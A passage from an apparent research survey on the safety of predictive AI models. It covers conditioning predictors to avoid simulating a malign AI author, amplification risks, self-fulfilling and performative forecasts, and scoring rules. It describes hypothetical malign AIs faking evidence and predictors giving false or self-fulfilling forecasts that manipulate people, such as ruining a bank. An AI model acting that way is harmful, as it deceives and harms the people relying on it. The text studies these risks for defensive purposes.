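Asking a predictor about the future is fairly safe if hostile AIs are unlikely to exist in that future, but dangerous if they are likely to. The method therefore seems to work only when things were going to go well anyway, unless users can steer the predictor towards worlds without such AIs.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests adding conditions that would slow AI progress, such as a disaster at computer chip factories, a steep rise in the price of computing, or a catastrophic solar flare. Another is a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive to continue their work for many years. These events only have to be plausible to the predictor and make an AI author less likely, so nobody has to want them to happen.

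Users can only condition the predictor on observations, such as a news report of a nuclear war, and a powerful AI could fake those. Suppose the predictor thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a malign superintelligence already exists and could fake any report. If the reports had a 1% chance of appearing honestly, there is about a 9% chance that the AI faked them. If they had only a 0.01% chance, that figure rises to about 91%. Each condition added as a safeguard makes the honest scenario less likely, so beyond some point, adding more increases the danger.

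The relevant probabilities are also the predictor's, not the user's. A predictor that understands international politics very well might consider nuclear war far less likely than its users do. If the predictor suspects that it is in a simulation, as in the malign-prior argument, no condition can rule that out, because the simulators could fake the evidence too.

Hubinger and his co-authors consider several other approaches:

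- **Predict the past.** If the training data stops at an early date, the predictor has less reason to suspect that a superintelligence already exists. But it also misses everything people have learned since. If it has read later data, a report of a nuclear war in 2020 contradicts what it knows, and it might conclude that the report is fiction or that an AI has manipulated the records.
- **Remove AI-written text from the training data.** The predictor might then learn never to predict an AI author. A single missed document would contradict that rule, though, and an AI could get around it by persuading people to write what it wants.
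- **Ask about worlds where the AIs are safe.** Users could specify that every major developer has adopted a particular safe design. They would first need to know of one. If the predictor is certain that the design doesn't work, reports of its success look like evidence of mistakes or manipulation.
- **Ask the predictor how to ask.** It is less surprising for humans to make progress on writing good conditions than to solve alignment, so a human author is more plausible. But users still need a reason to believe that this answer comes from a predicted human.

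They also recommend not asking for work beyond the predictor's abilities, since that raises the chance of an AI author without improving the output. To find the limit, users could write a list of increasingly unlikely conditions, measure the quality of the outputs, and stop when it no longer improves. They hope careful conditioning could safely produce anything that a highly capable group of people could do in perhaps five years under perfect circumstances. They accept that the approach fails beyond that, since no human could be the author.

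### Four ways to amplify an imitator

An imitation learner that copies one researcher produces roughly one researcher's work. Kosoy notes that it could do a little better by simulating the researcher on a good day, or with less of the noise in ordinary human behaviour. To get much more out of it, designers would have to amplify it by having it predict what the researcher would produce with more time, luck or help. Kosoy compares four ways to do this.

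| What the designers amplify | What the imitator predicts | Exposure to malign AI |
|---|---|---|
| Objective time | The user's answer after years of work | Any that appears during those years |
| Subjective time | The user's answer after reliving the same short period many times, with notes from the previous round | Today's risk, repeated in every round |
| Probability | The user's work over a short period, skewed towards outcomes the user marks as successes | About the same as for subjective time |
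| Parallel copies | The combined work of many copies of the user | Kosoy first thought it close to the background risk, then retracted this |

Objective time is the most powerful option and the least safe. The designers could give the simulated user a button for reporting an attack by a malign AI, but a surprise takeover might leave the user no chance to press it.

With subjective time, the user repeats the same stretch of the present, forgetting everything each time and relying on notes. Reading the notes takes time and hunches are hard to write down, but the risk depends on the present rate of AI takeover. If the annual risk is 0.1% today but averages 5% over the next 20 years, then 20 years of simulated work carries a risk of about 2% with subjective time and 64% with objective time. These rates are invented, and Kosoy warns that the present rate might already be considerable by the time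 anyone can build such an imitator.

Amplifying probability needs no notes, and the imitator only has to predict well from a single starting point. But the method isn't much safer. If the user solves the problem in one simulated day out of 1,000, and a malign AI takes over just as often and always marks the result as a success, then half of the results marked as successes are attacks.

Parallel copies work like a company, with managers giving tasks to subordinates through strictly defined channels. They only help with problems that people can divide up. Kosoy originally considered this the safest method because all the copies work through the same short period, so a thousand of them seemed to face only one period's risk. Kosoy later retracted this claim because the imitator would sample the outside world separately for each copy. One copy's day could be peaceful while another's contains a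 takeover, so a thousand copies bring a thousand chances of an attack. To prevent this, designers would have to define which events in one copy's world correspond to which events in another's, and Kosoy doesn't know how to do that.

### The risk over a thousand rounds

Suppose each round of subjective-time amplification has a 0.1% risk of a successful attack, and the designers run 1,000 rounds. If the risks are independent, the chance that no attack succeeds is

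0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

The chance of at least one successful attack is therefore about 63%. Kosoy gives the failure probability as 37%, but that is the chance that no attack succeeds in any round.

The total risk is lower if the rounds succeed or fail together. At one extreme, the imitator knows for certain whether an attack would succeed, and only the designers are unsure. To them, there is a 0.1% chance that every round contains a successful attack and a 99.9% chance that none does, so the risk over 1,000 rounds is still 0.1%. In an intermediate case, there is a 1% chance that the world is dangerous, with a 10% risk per round, and a 99% chance that there is no risk. Each round still has an average risk of 0.1%, but the total risk is about 1%.

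In all three cases, the designers should expect one successful attack on average. Correlation concentrates the attacks in a few worlds, which is better if a single attack is enough for disaster. Kosoy therefore recommends giving the imitator more information about the outside world, so that it can judge the danger with more confidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* applies the same reasoning to splitting research into many short, separate predictions. If each has an independent chance p of containing a deceptive AI, users should expect to encounter one after about 1/p predictions.

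Kosoy adds that fast AI progress favours the attacker, because the defences in a round depend on the technology available at its start, while the attacker can use whatever exists by its end. Letting the simulated user move the starting date forward would help, because the next round could then use defences built in the meantime. Later rounds can also use lessons about defence from earlier ones, so the early rounds contribute more of the risk.

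These calculations only count attacks that begin during a round, but the notes create another danger. In round 500, the user wakes up to find 499 rounds of research that seem to have appeared overnight. This is much less likely than the same research appearing over the usual length of time, so the predictor may infer that a superintelligence already exists and wrote it. For this reason, Hubinger and his co-authors rule out simply feeding one prediction into the next, and their argument seems to rule out the basic form of subjective-time amplification too. A predictor might eventually realise that a system like itself wrote the notes, but it could still assume that the system was malign.

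### Mistaking its own output for evidence

This problem arises because the predictor treats its own output as evidence about the world. Ortega and colleagues show in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) that the same mistake can occur without any hostile AI. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues explain it in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) with the example of a stock trader who always knows whether a share is about to rise or fall, and so always makes a profit by buying before a rise and selling before a fall.

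Suppose a predictor is trained on the trader's orders and profits, but not on the information behind the orders. If rises and falls are equally common, it correctly predicts that the trader will buy half the time and that every order will make a profit. If a program then places the predicted orders, they are random and half of them lose money. The predictor still predicts a profit every time, because buying was a sign in its training data that the share was about to rise, and it treats its own orders as the same sign.

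This is an auto-suggestive delusion. For example, a language model could guess that someone called Maxwell wrote a paper. Its input then includes the claim that Maxwell is the author, and in human writing such a claim usually comes from somebody who has checked, so the model becomes more confident in its own guess. Making the model bigger doesn't help, because its predictions about the people in its training data were already correct.

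Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that had 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct settings in every game, and the other five had new random ones each time. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so they never needed more than 15 moves. A small Transformer could learn the ten fixed settings but had no information about the other five. In a six-switch version with three unknown settings, flipping those three switches one after another tries only four of the eight combinations. A model trained on experts would still predict with near certainty that the lock was about to open.

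The proposed fix is to let the model play, record whether the lock really opened, and retrain it on the results. On the 15-switch lock, this made the model much better at recognising that the lock was still shut. Its measured delusion (a KL divergence between the model's probabilities of success and the correct ones) fell from 1.386 to 0.177. But the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model that learned only from random play opened 0.05%.

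### Expecting to play badly

A predictor can also be wrong about its own future actions. Douglas and colleagues describe a card game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and any other sequence loses.

Suppose a predictor learns from players who choose at random. An eighth of all games are wins that start with a diamond, and a quarter are wins that start with a heart. If we ask it to predict a winner's moves, it correctly starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. But a diamond would be better, because the simulated winner would always follow it with two more. The predictor avoids diamonds because most players in its data who started with one went on to lose. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. It makes simulated agents avoid plans that need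 several good moves in a row.

Retraining on the simulated player's own wins fixes this gradually. With perfect learning, the figures would be:

| Player | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Simulated winner | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that endless retraining leads to optimal play in any game with finitely many moves and situations, as long as the original players tried every option at least some of the time.

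Their experiment used noughts and crosses against a random opponent. The model first learned from all 255,168 possible games, and the researchers then told it to predict a winning player. With a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5, its average score when it went first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after one retraining and 0.83 after two. Its measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 but then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because incoherence is only guaranteed to disappear in the limit.

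### What the cure costs

*Shaking the foundations* offers a different remedy for delusions, which is to have the model treat its own actions as interventions. After placing its own order, the simulated trader would still give the share a 50% chance of rising, and would learn only from what happened next. This requires a causal model of the task or, in training, an expert who can see the hidden information. Delusions don't arise if nothing relevant is hidden.

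Retraining doesn't require an expert, but it does require real results. We can check whether an attempt to open a padlock worked, but not what would have happened after a nuclear war that never took place. Retraining on successful actions also makes the predictor more like an agent, which adds the risks of Kosoy's class V. It can also undermine careful conditioning, because training on AI-generated data makes a predictor more likely to predict AI authors, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models*.

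Douglas and colleagues suggest that designers might sometimes prefer to keep both flaws to limit what simulated agents can do. Incoherence looks more promising for this than delusion. An agent that expects to fail at long plans may avoid them, but the deluded trader keeps placing orders because it is certain each will make money.

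## How does a forecast make itself come true?

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with an invented story about a run on a bank. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, breaks the story into steps. One depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws their money. This makes a second depositor more likely to believe it and withdraw too, and so on until the bank fails. If they had all believed the bank was sound, it would have survived.

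Biggs adds the condition that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what happened. The depositors think the bank was insolvent all along and that they were right to get out. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* omits this condition, but the misunderstanding matters for predictors because their training data contains the same evidence that misled the depositors, a forecast of failure followed by a failure. The data would look the same if the bank had been doomed anyway. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know what would have happened after a different forecast.

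Forecasts can also defeat themselves, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that finds a fast side road for people leaving a concert. If enough drivers take it, the road jams.

### When an accurate public forecast exists

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a paper on whether a public forecast can be correct when the people it describes read it and react. Herbert Simon, who was interested in election polls, published a paper on the same question that year. According to *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023), all three concluded that it can, under fairly mild conditions.

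Let the response function f(p) be the real probability of an event once someone has announced the forecast p. If nobody reads the forecast, f is flat, because the event is equally likely whatever the forecast was. A published forecast is accurate only if f(p) = p, and such a value of p is called a fixed point.

If f is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, at least one fixed point must exist. After a forecast of 0%, the real probability is at least as high as the forecast, since it can't be negative. After a forecast of 100%, it is at most as high. Somewhere in between, the two must be equal. (The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.)

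This works even for forecasts that tend to defeat themselves. Suppose drivers avoid the side road when they expect a jam, so that if the navigation system announces a chance p of a jam, the real chance is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. If it announces 10%, the real chance is 82%, and if it announces 90%, the real chance is 18%. But if it announces 50%, the real chance is also 50%.

A jump in the response can remove the fixed point. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the event is certain after any forecast below 50% and impossible after any forecast of 50% or more, so every forecast is wrong. The chance of a jam would jump like this if all the drivers used exactly the same threshold. If their thresholds were spread evenly between 40% and 60%, the chance could fall smoothly over that range, and a forecast of 50% would be accurate again.

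The theorem doesn't help anyone find the fixed point. To find it, forecasters need to know f, including how much people will believe them, and Palacio-Vera notes that they may never learn this.

### Three accurate forecasts for one bank

There can also be several fixed points. Suppose a bank fails with a probability of 5% if the announced risk is 30% or less, and 99% if the announced risk is 60% or more. Between those values, the probability of failure rises in a straight line:

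f(p) = 0.05 + (0.94/0.3) × (p − 0.3).

The expected Brier loss is the same as for the rain forecaster, except that the true probability now depends on the forecast:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

| Announced risk | Real risk | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.11 |
| About 42% | About 42% | 0.243 |
| 60% | 99% | 0.162 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

The accurate forecasts are 5%, about 42% and 99%. Announcing 99% earns the best score but almost certainly ruins the bank. Among a thousand such banks, about 50 fail if the forecaster announces 5% and about 990 fail if the forecaster announces 99%, but the scoring loss is roughly a fifth as large in the second case.

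The Brier loss doesn't depend on whether the bank survives. At a fixed point, only the unpredictability term, p(1 − p), remains, and in this example it is smaller for the forecast of failure, which makes the outcome more certain. If the bank's risk in calm conditions were 0.5% instead of 5%, announcing that risk would give a loss of about 0.005, and the harmless forecast would have the lower loss. Scoring for accuracy therefore favours whichever outcome the forecast can make most predictable, whether good or bad.

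Palacio-Vera distinguishes two kinds of people who react to forecasts. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy, while "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. In a population of trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even if it would have been wrong had it stayed private. The main obstacle to such a forecast coming true is then the forecaster's credibility.

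Suppose the depositors in the bank example are more sceptical, and give half the weight to the announcement and half to their own estimate of 5%. They then react to an announced risk of 99% as they would to a fully believed forecast of 52%, which makes the real risk only about 74%. The fixed points at 42% and 99% have disappeared, and the only accurate forecast is 5%. A forecaster with a poor reputation can't ruin this bank and still be accurate, so the danger may grow as predictors earn people's trust.

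### What retraining does

Developers who notice that their forecasts no longer match reality usually retrain the model on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. They study what happens when developers keep retraining a model on outcomes it has influenced.

Suppose a predictor announces a single failure risk for a large number of similar banks each month, and each new forecast is the share of them that failed after the last one. If it starts at 41%, its forecasts are roughly 41%, 39%, 35%, 20% and then 5%, where they stay. If it starts at 42%, they are 42%, 43%, 44%, 50%, 69% and then 99%. A difference of one percentage point in the first forecast therefore decides whether the banking system survives. This happens because there is an unstable fixed point near 42%, where the forecast equals the share of banks that fail, and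 each step roughly triples any small distance from it.

Perdomo and colleagues define two goals that are easy to confuse:

- A model is **performatively stable** if it is the best model for the data that results from using it. Retraining would return the same model.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if it has the lowest loss of any model, when we score each one on the data that results from using it.

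For a single forecast scored with the Brier score, the stable forecasts are the fixed points of f, where the real chance equals the forecast. The bank therefore has three stable forecasts, of which only 99% is optimal. In other cases the optimal forecast isn't stable. In one of the paper's examples, a coin's bias shifts slightly towards the forecast. With suitable numbers, the only stable forecast is 75%, but a forecast of 83% scores a little better, even though the real chance is then 77%.

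Their main theorem says when retraining leads to a single stable model from any starting point. It uses three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. The other two describe the loss: it must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ, and its slope must not change faster than a rate β. Retraining converges if

ε < γ/β,

and each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

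For a single Brier forecast, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that the slope of f must stay strictly between −1 and 1. If the slope is 0.5, a forecast that starts 40 percentage points from the fixed point is within a tenth of a point of it after nine rounds of retraining. The bank's response function has a slope of about 3.1 in the middle, so the theorem doesn't apply. The side road's slope is −0.8, so retraining converges there, though the forecasts alternate between above and below 50% on the way.

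The limit on sensitivity is exact. If f(p) = 1 − p, the slope is −1 and 50% is an accurate forecast, but a predictor that starts at 90% will alternate between 90% and 10% forever. A loss with no upward curve can cause the same alternation even when the forecast barely affects the outcome. Suppose the forecast is a number between −1 and 1, the loss is the outcome times the forecast, and the outcome is a thousandth of the forecast. After a forecast of 0.1, the outcome is slightly positive, so a forecast of −1 minimizes the loss. That forecast makes the outcome slightly negative, so the next forecast is 1, and the forecasts keep alternating between −1 and 1.

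### From the theorem to real predictors

Perdomo and colleagues also ran a simulation with data on 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted on a loan. A model predicted who would default, and simulated applicants then changed three of their ten features, such as the number of credit lines they had open, to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could change their features only a little, but not when they could change them a lot. A method that needs less computation, taking one gradient step per round, also converged when applicants could change little, even though none of the settings met the theorem's condition for convergence. However, the applicants' reactions came from a formula and their chances of default never changed, so the simulation tested retraining rather than self-fulfilling forecasts.

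The theorem is hard to apply to neural networks because their loss usually isn't a bowl-shaped function of their weights. The original definition also lets the world react to the weights, whereas depositors react to the announced risk, not the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore makes the data depend on the network's predictions, and again uses repeated retraining to look for a stable model.

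The biggest gap is in data from real deployments. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset built by deploying many different models and recording how the world responded to each. Most experiments instead take a fixed dataset and add an invented reaction. Collecting real reactions would be expensive, slow and sometimes unethical. Drivers may adapt to a new navigation system within hours, but borrowers can take years to adapt to a new lending rule.

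The lack of data also limits what a predictor can learn about its own influence. If a bank forecaster has always announced 5%, its records don't show what would happen if it announced 99%. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this a lack of coverage. The forecaster could discover the more profitable forecast only by experimenting or by reasoning about how depositors behave.

Researchers in this field usually want to find the optimal model, since it has the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close if the loss is suitably curved and the world isn't too sensitive. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that a stable model can be far from optimal, and they develop methods that minimise the loss directly, taking the model's influence into account. This makes sense when people want a low loss. In the bank example, though,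 ordinary retraining from a forecast of 5% does not harm the bank, while a method that found the optimal forecast would destroy it.

### Is a predictor safe if it doesn't know it exists?

One hope is that a predictor would never look for such forecasts if it didn't know that its outputs affect the world. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) started a dispute about this. The story is about a powerful general-purpose prediction machine that might learn to manipulate the world through its predictions. An engineer in the story argues that if the machine treats its own answer as evidence, it will find that the probability of an event given that same event is always 1.

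John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that this wouldn't happen by default, because current learning algorithms look for patterns in data about themselves as they do in any other data. Maxwell called this dualism, because the machine might model an object called the Predict-O-Matic without giving it any special role. He also argued that a predictor can't use its answer as evidence while still working it out. He compared it to a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued, then realises that publishing this opinion would make investors sell and so make it false. The analyst can look for a different opinion that would still be true after publication, but this is an extra step, and there is no reason for an ordinary predictor to take it.

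The machine might rate its own next prediction as important and try to simulate itself. The simulated machine would then have to simulate itself too, and so on without end. Maxwell thought the machine would either get stuck or fall back on a rough model of itself, and he offered $100 for a clear explanation of what could go wrong.

Hubinger doubted that dualism would last. If a network has to model itself, it contains its prediction machinery twice, once to make predictions and once as part of its model of the world. Training tends to favour simpler networks, and using the same machinery for both would be simpler. Maxwell answered that having a brain doesn't teach anyone how brains work. He thought a machine could predict its own outputs well without recognising itself as an entity, and the two didn't settle the question.

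Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that if developers score each forecast after people have reacted to it, training will favour a model that finds fixed points, because it will predict better than one that ignores its influence. Maxwell said that this sounded more like reinforcement learning, and that he had meant training on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes. This resolved much of their disagreement, but Finnveden added that developers could easily slip from training on past data into the other kind without noticing, by letting a predictor forecast the future and training it on whatever happened.

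Demski pointed out that the machine and its users could reach a fixed point without either searching for one. Suppose someone often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to do whatever it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next predictions work even better as suggestions.

Kosoy gave an example in a comment on Maxwell's post. A machine predicts A or B each round, choosing each with the probability it currently assigns to it. A happens 99% of the time when the machine predicts A, and B always happens when it predicts B. The machine assumes that its predictions have no effect and learns only how often A occurs. If it predicts A in a fraction p of rounds, A occurs in only 0.99p of all rounds, so its estimate of A's probability keeps falling until it always predicts B.

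The machine in this example has no self-model, so a predictor can end up with self-fulfilling forecasts without knowing anything about itself. How quickly this happens depends on how the machine is trained. If it learns only from its most recent batch of data, the share of A halves in about 69 batches. If it gives all its past data equal weight, halving the average share takes about 2^100 times as much data as it started with, which will never happen. Retraining on fresh data, the standard response when forecasts go wrong, makes the effect fast enough to matter.

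### Believing in an accurate predictor

Even the rough self-model in Maxwell's proposal can cause problems. A commenter imagined a predictor whose only self-model is of a metal box that makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks it how likely their digital records are to survive for 100 years. A low answer would make them buy more paper, and therefore more paperclips, so the predictor predicts that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability. It gives that number because the number will be accurate once announced, and its false belief about the box becomes true because it held that belief.

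Maxwell accepted that there was a problem and described several versions of it in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019). In the simplest, a predictor only has to believe that some machine's predictions always come true. Suppose predictor A is forecasting whether our bank will fail, and expects the bank's customers to consult predictor B, which it has learned is extremely accurate. A writes a story about the future and revises it until it is plausible. A story in which B announces a 50% risk is implausible, because the real risk would then be 68% and B would be wrong. If A changes B's forecast to 68%, the real risk becomes 99%. The story becomes consistent when A changes the forecast to 99%, so A reaches a fixed point without considering its own influence.

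Maxwell admitted that this wouldn't necessarily happen. Changing one part of the story can make another part less plausible, so a search that makes small revisions might get stuck. But a consistent story is among the most plausible, and a good search would tend to find it. A search that kept a million possible stories and discarded those in which B was wrong would have the same result.

The chain of simulations could also lead to a fixed point. Suppose each machine underestimates its computing power and simulates a weaker version of itself, until the innermost one runs out of memory and gives a crude guess of 45%. The machine simulating it calculates that customers' response to a 45% forecast would make the real risk 52%, and reports 52%. The next one out reports 74%, and the one after that 99%. Operators who keep asking the same question could produce the same sequence if each new forecast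 takes the last one into account. Two predictors that read each other's forecasts could also produce it, even if neither has a model of itself.

For any of these routes to work, the predictor must know about, or react to, some forecast that people will hear, but it doesn't have to want anything or recognise the forecast as its own.

### Which fixed point does training choose?

*Predictors as Agents* argues that a predictor which can find fixed points will start to behave like an agent. In its example, a predictor watches an AI laboratory through a camera, and the researchers use its forecasts to make decisions. Such a complex setting probably has many fixed points, and the predictor would choose the one where the future is easiest to predict, because it would score best there.

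In the essay's example, Alice and Bob work in the laboratory and suspect each other of plotting. If the system predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he tries to make peace, and she supports him. Either forecast would come true, and the system would output the one whose outcome was simpler to predict. A much more powerful predictor might find a speech that makes everyone who hears it repeat it and then kill themselves. The essay leaves open whether such a speech exists, but argues that searching a huge set of fixed points for the most predictable future could lead to something extreme.

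The author later added a note saying that this argument is wrong. Suppose a generative model predicts A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and whichever it predicts comes true. Its new training data then contains 70% A and 30% B, which matches what it already predicts. Even if B is much easier to predict in detail, training on this data only improves the model's predictions of B's details and doesn't make it predict B more often. The author now expects the model's inductive bias to make it settle on a mixture that favours simpler fixed points, and this mixture could still look strange.

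Kosoy's example fits this correction. B's share grew because B always came true, while A sometimes didn't. If both predictions had fulfilled themselves equally reliably, neither would have had a systematic advantage, though chance could still have changed their shares.

The correction doesn't cover every kind of training. In the bank example, gradient descent on recorded outcomes moves the forecast towards the observed failure rate, so a predictor that starts near 5% stays there. Even a method that accounted for the forecast's influence would have trouble getting from 5% to 99% in small steps, because the expected loss rises to about 0.26 on the way. But if developers tried a thousand different forecasters, each in its own country, and kept the one with the lowest loss, they would keep the one that announced 99%, because it would look the most accurate.

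## When does a false forecast earn a better score?

The forecast that ruined the bank was accurate, but in many other cases the forecast with the best score is wrong even after people have reacted to it, so a predictor that optimises its score will give a false answer. A false answer can improve the score by making the event easier to predict. It can also improve later scores by making other events easier to predict, which Kosoy lists as a separate danger.

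### How honesty loses

Suppose the chance that a concert sells out depends on the announced chance p, because fans prefer concerts that other people want to see:

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p.

The only accurate forecast is 1/3. The expected Brier loss splits, as before, into a part for being wrong and a part for unpredictability.

| Announced chance | Real chance | Loss from being wrong | Loss from unpredictability | Total |
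|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 20% | 28% | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 60% | 44% | 0.026 | 0.246 | 0.272 |

The total simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2p², which is lowest at p = 0. The forecaster therefore scores best by calling a sell-out impossible, even though one in five concerts given that forecast will sell out.

If the predictor lowers its forecast one percentage point below the honest one, the real chance of a sell-out falls by 0.4 points, so the forecast is now 0.6 points too low. That error, once squared, adds only about 0.00004 to the penalty. But the lower chance of a sell-out makes the concert easier to predict, which cuts the penalty by about 0.0013. A small shift in the right direction nearly always improves the score, because the penalty for the error grows with the square of the shift, while the gain from easier prediction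 grows roughly in proportion to it. The gain disappears only if the forecast has no effect or the honest forecast is exactly 50%. The navigation system with the side road happened to have an honest forecast of 50%, so that forecast gets the best score.

The theory of scoring rules never guaranteed that honest forecasts score best when the forecaster can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that one of the theory's early papers, from 1956, explicitly assumed that the forecaster has no such influence.

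### How wrong the best forecast can be

If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of the expected loss must be zero there. For the Brier loss this gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function. The error on the left therefore grows with the forecast's influence and with its distance from 50%. When forecasts tend to fulfil themselves, the best one exaggerates. When they tend to defeat themselves, the best one is too close to 50%. For example, if the concert had a slope of −0.4 and the same honest forecast of 33%, the best announcement would be 37%, and the real chance would then be 32%.

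Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove limits on these errors for scoring rules in general. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier loss, if the slope stays between −a and a, the best-scoring forecast is at most a/2 away from the real chance. If a is below 1, it is also at most a/(2(1 − a)) away from the fixed point. When a is 0.4, these limits are 20 and 33 percentage points, and the concert example reaches both.

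In the simulations, the largest errors matched these limits for slopes up to 0.5 and then shrank. The smaller errors at steeper slopes are less reassuring than they seem. If the concert had a slope of 0.8 and the same fixed point, announcing 0 would make the real chance 6.7%, so the forecast would be less wrong than before only because it had done more to bring about what it predicted.

Switching to a different proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper rule has cases where the only fixed point isn't the best-scoring forecast, even if the world dampens the forecast's influence. They also show that for smooth response functions drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being accurate, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

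To gauge typical errors, they generated 1,000 random response functions for events with five possible outcomes. The search for the best-scoring forecast took too long in 52 cases. In the other 948, the average distance between that forecast and the real probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The functions were invented and linear, so the result is weak evidence of how large the errors would be for real events.

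For events with two outcomes, designers who know a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a scoring rule that makes the highest-scoring forecast as accurate as they like. Such a rule penalizes mistakes of the same size very unevenly. With an exponential rule of the kind used in the proof, keeping the error to one percentage point at a slope of 0.4 means penalizing a small mistake near 67% nearly 800 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that achieves this accuracy has a similar defect, and they expect an AI trained with one to forecast badly wherever the penalties are small. For events with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

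Punishing dishonesty reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) studies a model that includes the concert as a special case, and adds audits that are more likely to catch a forecaster whose report is further from the truth. If the expected penalty equals the squared distance from the honest forecast, the best announcement for the concert rises from 0 to 28%. A larger penalty brings it closer to 33%, but no finite penalty makes it reach 33%.

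Another idea is to ask the forecaster what would happen under each possible reaction to the forecast. This can remove the forecast's influence on the probabilities, but the forecaster may still influence which reaction people choose. Boeken and colleagues give an example from Covid-19 policy. Suppose infections will surge with a probability of 95% if the government does nothing and 40% if it imposes social distancing. After an honest forecast, the government imposes distancing, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.24. If the forecaster instead claims that distancing would make a surge 99% likely, the government does nothing. The forecaster is then scored only on the 95% forecast, which is correct, and its expected loss falls to 0.0475. The false claim about distancing is never scored, because the government didn't try distancing. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules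 can't rule this out in general.

### Giving up accuracy now for easier questions later

In the cases so far, the false forecast changed the event it was about. A predictor that makes many forecasts can also improve its overall score with a false forecast that doesn't change the event it is about.

Suppose a regulator is equally likely to approve or reject a new drug, and ignores all forecasts. An honest forecast of 50% has an expected loss of 0.25. The company that makes the drug does read forecasts, and it has ten follow-up projects that each have an even chance of going ahead. If the predictor announces a 90% chance of rejection, its expected loss on the regulator's decision rises to

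0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41.

But suppose the company becomes discouraged, and each project now has a 99% chance of being cancelled. The predictor can forecast this accurately, with an expected loss of 0.0099 per project.

| Forecast of rejection | Loss on the regulator's decision | Loss on the ten projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.25 | 2.50 | 2.75 |
| 90% (false) | 0.41 | 0.099 | 0.509 |

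A myopic predictor, which optimises only the score of its present forecast, does not give the false forecast, because 0.41 is a worse score than 0.25. A predictor that optimises its total score does. The false forecast worsens the present score by 0.16 but improves the score on each project by 0.24, so one project would be enough to outweigh the loss. With all ten, the false forecast gives a better total if each forecast counts for more than about 40% as much as the one before it.

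Myopia doesn't prevent the false forecast in the concert example, though, because that forecast improves its own score. Whether myopia helps also depends on what counts as one forecast. The predictor in *Predictors as Agents* outputs probabilities for everything a camera will see, with less weight on the more distant future. If a single report covers both the regulator's decision and the ten projects, the whole trade falls within one forecast's score, and a myopic predictor could accept it too.

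### What training compares

A better score for a false forecast matters only if it can affect training. That depends on whether training compares forecasts on the same outcome or on different ones.

Suppose training scores the honest forecast of 33% and the false forecast of 0% against the same concert, and the fans have seen only one of them. If they saw the honest forecast, the expected loss is 0.222 for the honest forecast and 0.333 for the false one. If they saw the false forecast, the expected loss is 0.178 for the honest forecast and 0.200 for the false one. The honest forecast scores better in both cases, because anything that makes the concert more predictable helps both forecasts. But if each forecast goes to fans in a different city and is scored on the concert it affects there, the false forecast scores better, with an expected loss of 0.200 against 0.222 for the honest one.

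| Kind of training | What it compares forecasts on | Does influence pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a fixed archive | The same past outcomes | No |
| Gradient descent on each new outcome | The same recent outcome | Not directly |
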